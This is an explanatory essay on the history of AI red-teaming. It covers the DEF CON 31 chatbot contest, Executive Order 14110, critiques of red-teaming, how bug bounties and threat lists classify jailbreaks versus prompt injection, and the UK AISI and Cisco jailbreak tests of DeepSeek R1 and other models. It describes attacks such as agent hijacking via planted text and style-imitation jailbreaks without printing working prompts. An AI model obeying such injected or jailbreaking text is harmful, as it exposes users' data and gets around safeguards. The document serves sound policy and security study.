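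The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) made the plan public on 4 May, naming Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Cohere and Meta joined later. In return, the companies obtained two conditions: contestants would not know whose model they were attacking, and the organisers would wait six months before disclosing flaws. In CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, Cattell called the agreements "more constraining than I'd like".

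The organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, lists the National Science Foundation and the Congressional AI Caucus among the other backers. Scale AI built the platform. A third organiser, the non-profit Humane Intelligence, led the design of the challenges under Rumman Chowdhury, who had run an ethics team at Twitter.

### Twenty-one challenges

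At DEF CON 31 in August 2023, each contestant had 50 minutes at one of 156 locked-down laptops to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible by chatting with the unnamed models. Contestants submitted conversations they thought had met a challenge, and judges decided whether they earned points. The three top scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. Cattell kept a therapist on call in case the output upset anyone, but nobody asked for one.

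The organisers published their transparency report in 2024. According to its summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), 2,244 people tested eight models over two and a half days and produced more than 17,000 conversations. An earlier set of the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, gives the wording of each challenge and its number of conversations. Contestants submitted 6,384 conversations, and the judges accepted 2,702 of them. The table below sorts the challenges by what a contestant had to get from the model.

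| What the contestant had to get | Challenges | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement, such as a made-up law, a wrong sum or a claim to be human | 10 | 8,128 |
| A harmful answer, such as a defence of child marriage or instructions for spying on someone | 7 | 4,756 |
| Answers that contradicted each other or treated groups differently | 2 | 857 |
| A secret or an access right | 2 | 3,728 |

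By this count, 19 of the 21 challenges concerned things a model should not say and two concerned security in the older sense. In one, contestants had to extract a hidden credit card number. In the other, the model played the systems administrator of an invented company, and contestants had to persuade it to make them administrators too. Some of these classifications are debatable. One challenge asked for bad advice on topics such as passwords, and counting it as security would raise the total to three. Two more had "prompt injection" in their titles, but contestants only had to get a harmful response out of the model they were talking to, which is a jailbreak.

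The contestants' own interests were less lopsided. The two security challenges made up a tenth of the list and attracted a fifth of the conversations, and the credit card challenge was the most popular of all. (Repeated attempts count as separate conversations, so the figures partly reflect how long people kept trying.)

In every challenge, the contestant typed the attack and read the result. None tested indirect prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in something the model reads for someone else, although Greshake and colleagues had published that attack six months earlier. The forbidden-output framing may partly explain this omission, but the challenges were also meant to test principles from the *Blueprint*. The organisers' slides label each challenge with the relevant principles, and "algorithmic discrimination" appears beside 11 of the challenges. The *Blueprint* came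 out before ChatGPT, so the fame of DAN cannot explain its contents. A realistic test of indirect prompt injection would also have needed an application with documents or email for the model to read, and Cattell had about three months after the negotiations to prepare everything.

Reporters at the event found plenty of forbidden and false text. CyberScoop's reporter met Jacob Kuchinsky, an 11-year-old who was proud of getting a model to give him directions to a volcano that did not exist. Carlos Moreno, who runs a cultural non-profit in Tulsa, asked about an early Oklahoma politician and got a flattering account that left out the politician's part in passing racist laws. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2023) described the contest as hacking with words instead of code. CyberScoop did mention in passing that attackers could trick models into running code through data the models retrieve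 online.

Unlike in ordinary security testing, the judges could disagree about whether an attack had succeeded. One challenge asked contestants to make a model call one group of people less valuable than another, and someone got a model to say that doctors were worth more than people in other professions. Some judges thought this was a harmless remark about the value of a job to society. Chowdhury thought it did rank people, because not everyone has the same chance of becoming a doctor. The credit card challenge would have been easier to judge, since a contestant either had the hidden number or did not. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at Cohere, told CyberScoop that red-teaming for language models was "super poorly defined".

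White House officials saw the difference as an advantage. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the science office, tried the challenges herself and told reporters that AI red-teaming differed from cybersecurity because it was about how people interact with the technology. On 29 August her colleague Alan Mislove gave the office's conclusions in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023). He wrote that the event had shown that outside red-teaming was an effective way to find new risks, including bias and discrimination as well as security flaws, and that it had helped create norms for continuous testing by outsiders.

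Mislove acknowledged that the organisers were still analysing the results, so his conclusions reflect what the White House hoped red-teaming would do more than what the contest had found. One of the main findings of the later analysis was that the most successful strategies, such as asking for a story or speaking with authority, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. The organisers concluded that users could lead a model into false answers by accident.

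### What the executive order called red-teaming

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 3(d) of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" to find vulnerabilities and other flaws in an AI system, often with its developers' help. Examples of flaws included "harmful or discriminatory outputs", undesirable behaviour, limitations and risks from misuse.

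A security professional would have used "red-teaming" more narrowly. When a bank hires a red team, the team imitates a real adversary with a goal, such as stealing customer records. It may send staff a fake email, look for an unpatched server or walk in through an unlocked door, and the bank learns whether the attack works and whether anyone notices. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out that most traditional definitions centre on imitating attacks against an organisation's security, whereas the order's definition was not limited to security and did not necessarily require an attack. Under the order, a researcher who asked a model a thousand ordinary questions about job applicants and compared the answers by race could count as a red-teamer.

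The definition was broad enough to cover prompt injection. The order defined an AI system as any software, application or tool that works wholly or partly by using AI, so an email assistant that obeyed instructions in a stranger's message would have had a vulnerability under the order's definition. However, none of the examples involved a third party attacking the user. A company could have spent its whole testing budget on asking forbidden questions and still accurately called the work AI red-teaming.

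The contest may have shaped the order's wording, which closely resembles the DEF CON challenges. Mislove's office had helped design the contest, and his account of contestants trying to make models produce "undesirable outputs" is close to the order's language. But the order also named the *Blueprint* as one of the steps the administration would build on, and the contest drew on the same document, so the resemblance may come from a common source.

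Section 3(k) of the order also dealt with the unreliability of refusals. It defined a class of powerful models that could pose serious risks, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by automating cyberattacks. A model belonged to this class even if its developer had added safeguards against such misuse. The previous eleven months of jailbreaks supported this rule, because safeguards that people regularly bypass with prompts are a poor reason to treat a model as harmless. The drafters gave no reason for the clause, though, and they may have been thinking of people who retrain a model to remove its refusals, since the same definition covered models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous.

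The order also made red-teaming, a method few AI researchers had heard of a year earlier, part of federal policy. It told the Commerce Department to develop guidelines for the tests. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, companies building the most advanced systems had to run the tests and give the government the results before release.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, reproduced by CustomsMobile, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an action plan within 180 days. The new order defined only "artificial intelligence", so it did not replace the revoked definition of AI red-teaming. Government testers in several countries still kept trying to jailbreak models. In June 2026 the White House returned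 to the subject with a voluntary framework. Companies that take part may face closer questions about their red-teaming results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Security theatre and the case for a crowd

Some of the earliest criticism came from people close to the contest. Within a week of the event, *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023) questioned the enthusiasm for red-teaming as a strategy against the harms of AI. Borhane Blili-Hamelin worked for the AI Vulnerability Database, one of the contest's partner organisations. In October, the three worked with Friedler and others on *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society. Security engineers had used red-teaming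 to find and fix faults, and the brief objected to how much more people now expected of it.

Feffer, Sinha and their co-authors (2024) made the best-known version of the complaint in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They examined recent cases of red-teaming in the AI industry and surveyed the research literature to find out what the practice consisted of. They accepted that companies might use red-teaming effectively in private, and that it could be a useful umbrella term for efforts to reduce harm. But they argued that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk, on the basis of the public definitions, came close to "security theater", a phrase Schneier had popularized two decades earlier for measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them.

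*Research paper*, a reader's summary by levon003 (2024), lists the problems the case studies identified: the exercises had little structure and did not cover everything, the choice of testers biased the results, and companies' reluctance to publish methods and findings made the work less useful to others. The DEF CON contest had more structure than most, with fixed challenges and judges, but the complaints about testers and publication also apply to it. The organisers had agreed to keep the models anonymous, so the public could not use the results to decide which chatbot to trust.

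Feffer and Sinha separated risks that depend on context from risks that do not, and placed leaks of private information and help with phishing in the second group. In the same summary, levon003 objected that these need context too. The objection is a good one and is especially important for agents, because a tester who looks only at the text a model produces cannot tell whether the manager or a stranger asked for the sales figures.

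*AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?* (2024) also raises concerns about secrecy. It observes that companies present red-teaming as proof of responsibility and regulators rely on it to prevent harm, while the public knows very little about how testers work or whose values guide them. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, describes a limit that would remain even if companies published everything. A red team can prove that a weakness exists but can never prove that none does, so its results show only what happened under particular conditions. The company planning the exercise also has to guess in advance which harms to look for, and a red team that is not asked to look for prompt injection will probably not find any.

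Critics from the security side later reached a similar view. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that AI developers kept the security term but lost much of the method. On this account, red-teaming should be an exercise in critical thinking about whether a proposed solution will hold up, and current efforts focus too narrowly on technical flaws in the models. This criticism is compatible with the worry that the White House had stretched the term too far, because a test can cover dozens of social harms and still examine only a model's replies in a chat window.

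In response to the charge that amateurs with 50 minutes each could not test anything properly, the organisers argued that many harms depend on context that a small team of experts lacks. Chowdhury welcomed the order's requirement for companies to red-team their systems, but told ITPro Today that public exercises bring in more diverse perspectives than a typical professional team. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that the company had a large evaluation team but could not do red-teaming on this scale internally.

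Some of the evidence for this is persuasive. At a trial run at Howard University in July 2023, Cattell found several submissions that he lacked the cultural background to grade. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student who grew up speaking German, compared the models' answers in his two languages and found them more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German. Moreno noticed what was missing from the Oklahoma history because he already knew it. An English-speaking security team in California could easily have overlooked all of these.

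But anecdotes can't establish that a crowd finds more than experts do. Testing that would require comparing the crowd's results with those of a small professional team given the same models for a similar number of hours, and the contest as the organisers describe it included no such team. The argument is also stronger for some harms than for others. Local knowledge helps a person recognise a slur or a slanted history, but it would not have helped anyone in Las Vegas discover that an assistant could leak a user's email, because the organisers did not ask contestants to look for such leaks.

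The critics and organisers later came closer to agreement. Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* summarises a report that supports public involvement, as the organisers did, and calls for critical thinking beyond technical stress tests. The AI Village accepted that collecting striking examples was not enough. Its *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explained that a developer can dismiss any single bad answer as a fluke, since nobody expects a model to be right every time. Contestants in 2024 had to submit enough examples to demonstrate a tendency. The developer could accept or reject each report, and independent experts helped settle disputes.

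The target also changed. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a grand prize winner's account, the organisers wanted more than one-off jailbreaks and asked for flaws missing from the model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model is supposed to do. This made the contest more like security bug reporting, in which the finder has to show that a product departs from what its maker promised. After the 2024 conference, CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* still asked whether companies mostly tested their systems by typing prompts or also tried the other routes an attacker might use. In announcing the third contest, in 2025, the AI Village declared that "AI red teaming is broken" because small teams were making discoveries too slowly, and it again proposed a large crowd as the remedy.

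## How bug bounties, threat lists and researchers classified jailbreaks

On 11 April 2023, about three weeks before the White House announced the DEF CON contest, OpenAI opened a bug bounty with rewards from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries" (OpenAI, 2023). It had to decide whether to pay for jailbreaks. Contest organisers can reward whatever makes a good challenge, but a company that runs a bounty has to read every report and pay for the valid ones. OpenAI's list of exclusions is therefore good evidence of what its security staff regard as a flaw.

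OpenAI's bug bounty excluded jailbreaks by name. Hypertext, a South African technology site, reprinted the list of exclusions, which also covered getting the model "to say bad things to you" or to explain how to do bad things. According to SC Media, OpenAI called the content of prompts and answers "strictly out of scope". The company made an exception for content problems that also had a verifiable effect on the security of one of its services, so a prompt injection that leaked someone's data could still qualify.

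OpenAI's reason, according to the rules TechTarget quoted, was that safety problems in a model "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. The company asked people to report them on a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. OpenAI's rules put the forbidden-output framing into practice by describing a jailbreak in terms of what the chatbot said, and the words "to you" made the attacker the only audience.

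### How the other companies drew the line

Google classified attacks by whom they harm. In a table published in October, Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt injections that are invisible to victims and change their accounts. It rejected reports of misleading or rule-breaking content that people produce "in your own session", such as jailbreaks, and of harmful answers that anyone could already find online. Google's security staff had separated jailbreaks from prompt injection within eight months of the attack on Bing Chat, while many journalists still confused the two.

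In October 2025 Google started a separate reward programme for AI. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that the programme excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. Google now based rewards on the harm an attack caused rather than the technique used. It offered up to $20,000 for altering a victim's account or data in a flagship product and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. A prompt injection that did either would presumably still qualify.

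Microsoft reached a similar position in stages. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the company's "bug bar", the scale its staff use to rate flaws, to AI products. The following June, Microsoft (2024) argued that staff should rate a jailbreak's consequences rather than give the jailbreak a severity of its own. It considered harmful text shown to one user a limited incident, and a jailbreak more serious if it made a system take automated actions or showed content to other people. By the end of 2024, Microsoft was telling bounty hunters that prompt injections affecting only the attacker would not normally earn a reward.

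In the version of its bug bar in force in June 2026, Microsoft rates a prompt injection that steals another user's data as "Critical", the top rating, if it needs no click, and "Important" if it needs one. Microsoft cites Greshake and colleagues and Rehberger as its references for the attack, so the link from public demonstrations to a company rule is unusually clear. Those demonstrations showed prompt injection, however, not models giving forbidden answers. Microsoft handles harmful content, from information about biological weapons to bad language, in a separate table, where staff decide only whether to investigate and give no severity rating. Getting a product to reveal its hidden instructions, as Liu did with Bing Chat, does not count as a vulnerability.

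Anthropic was more willing to pay for jailbreaks. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes the company as actively seeking reports on "model safety concerns" in Claude and notes that it expanded its bounty to cover its safeguards. As of August 2026, Anthropic ran a bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

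OpenAI later made a similar exception. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first accepted applicant to get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions with a single universal jailbreak, more than OpenAI had offered for any flaw in 2023. The company still had not found a way to patch jailbreaks like ordinary bugs, but it had evidently decided that some forbidden answers were dangerous enough to justify paying for jailbreaks that produced them.

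On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do harm. The company again excluded jailbreaks in general, giving rude language and easily searchable information as examples of what it would not reward. OpenAI put agent hijacking under safety, although it meets the traditional test for a security flaw, and staff can move reports between its safety and security programmes. To qualify, a hijack must work at least half the time. One that works a third of the time would not qualify, though any attacker able to send several emails could still use it.

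### Reasons for leaving jailbreaks out

These companies are among the most active on the subject. Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI vendors and found that 96 had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. For each type of flaw, the table shows how often the policies that named it accepted or excluded it.

| Type of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
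|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors were clearly more willing to accept a flaw when it broke a familiar security rule. Across all types of excluded AI flaw, the most common reason for exclusion was a lack of demonstrable impact, which Piao and colleagues counted eight times. Vendors also regarded the behaviour as normal for a model (seven times) or objected that nobody could reproduce the problem reliably (five times). OpenAI's reason, that the problem could not be patched, appeared only twice.

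Companies still have a good reason not to pay for every version of a jailbreak. Users reword a jailbreak once it stops working, as they did with DAN, so a company would keep paying for reports of the same weakness. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* makes a related distinction. A security vulnerability is a loophole that requires a fix, whereas an abuse risk often comes with a useful feature, so Google keeps the feature and tries to limit its misuse.

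In most cases, the lack of a victim is also a good reason not to treat a jailbreak as a security bug, and a security team that investigates swearing has less time for reports of stolen email. Piao and colleagues compare this to a spell-checker correcting an abusive letter, which nobody calls a bug. The private bounties focus on weapons, where an answer could help the user hurt someone else.

Piao and colleagues worry about the first argument because, if a flaw can't be fixed directly, companies are selling products they admit they cannot repair. They also found that the policies cover different problems from the ones the public hears about. Among 319 reported incidents involving vendors in their sample, discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% and misinformation for 15%, while most policies concentrate on technical attacks. But the incidents came from a public database that relies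 heavily on press reports, so it would reflect any preference journalists had for stories about offensive answers.

### Lists that put jailbreaks under prompt injection

Security teams also rely on shared lists of threats to decide what to test for and what to call it. Three are especially influential. OWASP, a non-profit best known for ranking the risks to websites, publishes a Top 10 list of risks to applications built on language models. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes AI 100-2, a taxonomy of such attacks.

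Bug bounties, threat lists and researchers have all grouped jailbreaks with prompt injection. Pillar Security describes this grouping in ATLAS and in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list, where prompt injection is the first entry. In January, Willison (2024) reviewed NIST's taxonomy, which had separate sections on direct and indirect prompt injection. NIST had put jailbreaking in the section on direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. The taxonomy did distinguish users who type an attack from outsiders who plant one, and that difference matters more to a potential victim than what the attack is called.

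OWASP's grouping then spread to bounty hunters. Piao and colleagues found that HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bounties for other companies, had added OWASP's list to the categories researchers choose from when they submit a report. Forty-nine vendors in the study used such platforms but did not mention AI in their own policies. A researcher reporting a flaw to one of them could use the platform's categories as a guide but had no assurance that the vendor would accept the report.

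The case for grouping the attacks is that they work in much the same way. Pillar Security notes that in both, someone changes a model's behaviour with carefully written input. A single category also keeps the list simpler. Willison (2026) describes a later study by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that strengthened this case. It found that models identify a passage's source more by its style than by the markers around it. An attacker can therefore get a forbidden answer or hijack an assistant by imitating the style of a more trusted source. When the researchers reworded their attacks to remove the resemblance, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

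Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection also fail in similar ways. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes how researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. Attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found almost no successful attacks. Model developers therefore have good reason to study both problems together.

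Willison had made the opposite case on 5 March 2024, in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He argued that people who confused prompt injection with jailbreaking assumed that protecting against it meant censoring the model. Some had good reason to dislike filters, since a clumsy one might refuse to explain how to "kill" (stop) a program. They then dismissed prompt injection as someone else's problem, even though it could let an attacker steal their password-reset emails.

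Willison conceded that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. For example, the automated attacks of Zou and colleagues could also defeat prompt injection defences that use AI to detect attacks. He doubted that anyone could still restore the original meaning of "prompt injection", a term he had coined.

Some people writing guides to language models confused jailbreaking with prompt injection. In December 2023, Willison found that Meta's guide for developers mentioned prompt injection once and described it as attempts "to circumvent content restrictions". Sander Schulhoff made a similar mistake while writing for Learn Prompting, a site that teaches people to use language models. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024), he admits that he long thought jailbreaking was a type of prompt injection, until a conversation on X changed his mind.

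There is less evidence that the confusion led people to ignore real attacks. Willison's best example of a company dismissing an attack is Writer.com, which sold AI writing tools to businesses. On 29 November 2023, Greshake and the security company PromptArmor told Writer.com that text hidden on a web page could make its assistant leak a customer's private documents. Six days later, Writer.com replied that this was not a security issue because real customer accounts could not access websites. The leak appeared to be fixed by 18 December. Writer.com underrated the attack, but its stated reason had nothing to do with jailbreaks or censorship.

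The groupings serve different people. A developer trying to make a model more robust can reasonably group attacks by their cause. Someone choosing protection for an email assistant needs to know who could attack it and what they could take, and OWASP wrote its list for people who build applications. Blue41, a security group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, instead suggests treating jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as one way to achieve it. This allows for the overlap between the terms, but it leaves out prompt injections whose purpose is theft.

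### "Do not write that jailbreak paper"

*Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay by Javier Rando of ETH Zurich, argued that jailbreaks were getting too much attention. ICLR Blogposts published it for a major machine learning conference. Rando complained that jailbreak researchers were now competing for slightly higher attack success rates, much as research teams had competed for years to recognise images slightly more accurately on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures.

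Rando asked anyone starting a project to consider whether it would reveal a new weakness or only exploit a known one more efficiently. Everyone already knew that role-play could get past refusals, so another fictional scenario taught little. Showing that a small change to a blocked prompt made it work again didn't help either, because blocking a prompt had never repaired the underlying weakness. He noted that researchers testing a model's robustness still used the original automated attack of Zou and colleagues more than its slightly improved successors. He wanted papers that broke defences their makers had called robust, or that examined new kinds of system, including agents. He thought that, by default, researchers should avoid working on new jailbreaks.

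Colleagues disagreed, and Rando added their replies to the essay. Some doubted that researchers could judge the importance of their own work and wanted reviewers to share the task. He accepted this but thought self-examination still helped. Others argued that even minor papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge that might lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed, but would have preferred those people to work on more promising problems. Another reply was that commercial systems were becoming harder to break. He attributed most of this to the growing number of hidden components around the models, and noted that people had still broken every system in some way.

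Rando's complaint was about novelty, not forbidden answers, but some of the difficulty comes from using a forbidden answer as the measure of success. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains this by comparison with older research on image recognition. In that research, an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, and the attack succeeded if the program then mislabelled the picture. Researchers could agree on the limit and count the mistakes.

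A jailbreaker can write anything at any length, and nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer. Early studies searched the model's reply for certain phrases. Later ones used a second language model to judge the reply, but this judge may count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless or useless. The jailbreak may also work on the judge. A developer could also build the same judge into a defence and block every reply it flags, which would give the defence a perfect score without making it secure. Human judges do not solve the problem either, because a non-expert cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

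Companies make comparison harder still by changing their products without notice. If an attack works in March and fails in May, an outsider can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has blocked that one prompt. Rando and colleagues therefore distinguish progress against typical attacks, which they think is probably real, from progress against the best attack anyone can find, of which they see little. They also point out that a user can split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions, in answer to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than older attacks because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context.

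Prompt injection has most of the same problems, but success is often easier to recognise because researchers can check whether the assistant took the injected action, such as sending an email. The tests are harder to set up, however. They require a realistic agent with tools and tasks, and in early 2025 few freely available models could use tools well. A jailbreak study needed only a model and a list of forbidden questions. This convenience could explain much of the large number of jailbreak papers, even without any influence from news stories about DAN.

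### Nowhere to report a jailbreak

By 2026 some researchers objected to the exclusions for a different reason. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complained in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that people who found dangerous jailbreaks often had no safe way to tell the company concerned. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. Both would gain from more open channels, but they support their complaint with published rules and their own attempts to report jailbreaks.

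In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, a universal jailbreak with partly redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He used the email address xAI gave for such problems and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the feedback tools in Google's product, which let them mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint, but not describe a method that worked on many questions. Google did not promise to act, and held that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disputed this, because some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

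They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route, and criticised both companies for requiring secrecy about jailbreaks involving weapons. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A researcher whose jailbreak also works on other companies' models may therefore not be free to warn those companies. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Each company also grades the reports it receives, often by unpublished criteria, and has an interest in finding that its safeguards held.

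Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed secrecy terms that end once the company has fixed the problem or had a reasonable time to do so. They also wanted published grading criteria and an independent body to receive reports and pass them to every affected company. Their model was CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several universities had released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

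CERT/CC had published a notice about jailbreaks that worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots, so it was possible to report one. But the centre described them as "of low severity on their own", much as the companies' security teams would have. A channel that accepted more jailbreaks would have to sort the few dangerous ones from many trivial ones, and Piao and colleagues found that vendors were already struggling with reports that had no security implications. The proposed body would grade submissions against a common standard and check who was sending them, though nobody had yet tried this on a large scale.

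Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspected that companies become more open when pressed. After the US government acted against Fable 5, Anthropic let anyone report cyber jailbreaks of the model without an agreement, but it still required one for jailbreaks involving biological weapons.

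## Government jailbreak tests and the case of DeepSeek, 2024 to 2025

In May 2024, while companies were still working out how to classify jailbreaks, the British government published its own measurements of them. Its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) had attacked models in April that the public already used. In a progress report, the institute described government safety testing as its first "product" (UK AISI, 2024).

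### How the UK institute tested jailbreaks

UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* appeared on 20 May, the day before an AI summit opened in Seoul. It covered five language models from major developers, which it identified only by colours, and gave jailbreak results for four of them.

People who posted DAN screenshots chose their best results, and the institute's staff designed their test to avoid this kind of selection. They developed one attack for each model, tuned it on a small set of harmful questions, and measured how well it worked on questions they had not used for tuning. Some questions came from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that models should refuse. The staff wrote others, asking for information that people would rarely need for a harmless purpose. They also asked each model the same questions without the attack, for comparison.

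Without an attack, most models rarely complied, although one answered 28% of the institute's own questions. With the attack, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five tries.

A model can comply and still give a useless answer, so the staff also checked whether the attacks made the models less accurate. Because they had no answer key for the harmful questions, they applied the attacks to harmless questions on similar subjects and found no substantial drop in correct answers. This suggests that a jailbroken model's harmful answers could be correct too, though the institute did not measure that directly.

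The institute also tested agents, but only to see what they could do. The better agents completed 20% to 40% of tasks that would take a software engineer less than an hour, and none of the longer tasks. In its post, the institute reported no test of indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated more than a year earlier.

Journalists mostly reported the jailbreaks. In *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs*, Engadget asked sarcastically who could have seen this coming. *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds* (Villegas, 2024), published in a Scottish politics magazine, covered prompts for harmful outputs. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024) described the models as four of the most used chatbots, although the institute had said only that they were publicly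 available models from major labs.

TechCentral.ie's *Popular LLMs are insecure, UK AI Safety Institute warns* (2024) presented the finding as a warning to chief information officers. An executive who reads that a product is "insecure" will probably worry about the company's own data, which the jailbreak test had not examined. The institute had withheld the models' names, so the executive could not tell whether the company used one. It had also written that its work gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe".

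### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

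The announcement did not mention jailbreaks, so it is not evidence that the May 2024 results led to the new name. It used "security" mainly to mean protecting the country from people who misuse AI, whereas bug bounties mainly protect a product and its users. A jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon is clearly a security problem in the government's sense.

The renamed institute would also "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although the 2023 DEF CON red-teaming contest had tested for discrimination. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that this could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed.

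Ten days after the renaming, Kyle told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He did not name a country, but governments had been alarmed about a Chinese model for a month.

### Fifty prompts for DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released its R1 model in late January 2025. R1 performed about as well as the best American models on some tests and reportedly cost only about $6 million to train. It was also an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run on their own computers. The release upset financial markets, and security companies began testing R1 at once. Fortune (2025) reported on 29 January that Kela, a company that tracks cybercrime, had got R1 to help with ransomware, toxins and explosives, and had called it "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT.

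Two days later Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells AI security products, published the percentage of attacks that succeeded against R1. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had picked 50 prompts at random from the 400 in HarmBench. For each one, a program searched automatically for a wording that would get the model to comply. The researchers set R1's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary, to zero to make the results reproducible. Software then checked for refusals, with some human oversight. The assessment cost less than $50.

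The program succeeded with all 50 prompts, an attack success rate of 100%. The table shows results for R1 and three of the other models, using figures from Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* and Futurism.

| Model | Attack success rate | Prompts out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 50 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 48 |
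| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 18 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 26% | 13 |

Cisco also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, every model except R1 and o1 scored between 36% and 96%.

Many readers learned only R1's result from the table. Fortune (2025) wrote that R1 had "failed every single test". Cisco said that R1's result contrasted "starkly" with those of other leading models. This was true of o1, but Llama's score differed from R1's by only two prompts. Several commenters on Cisco's post pointed out that the two scores were similar. Others objected to the test itself, and one called it a "self-censorship benchmark".

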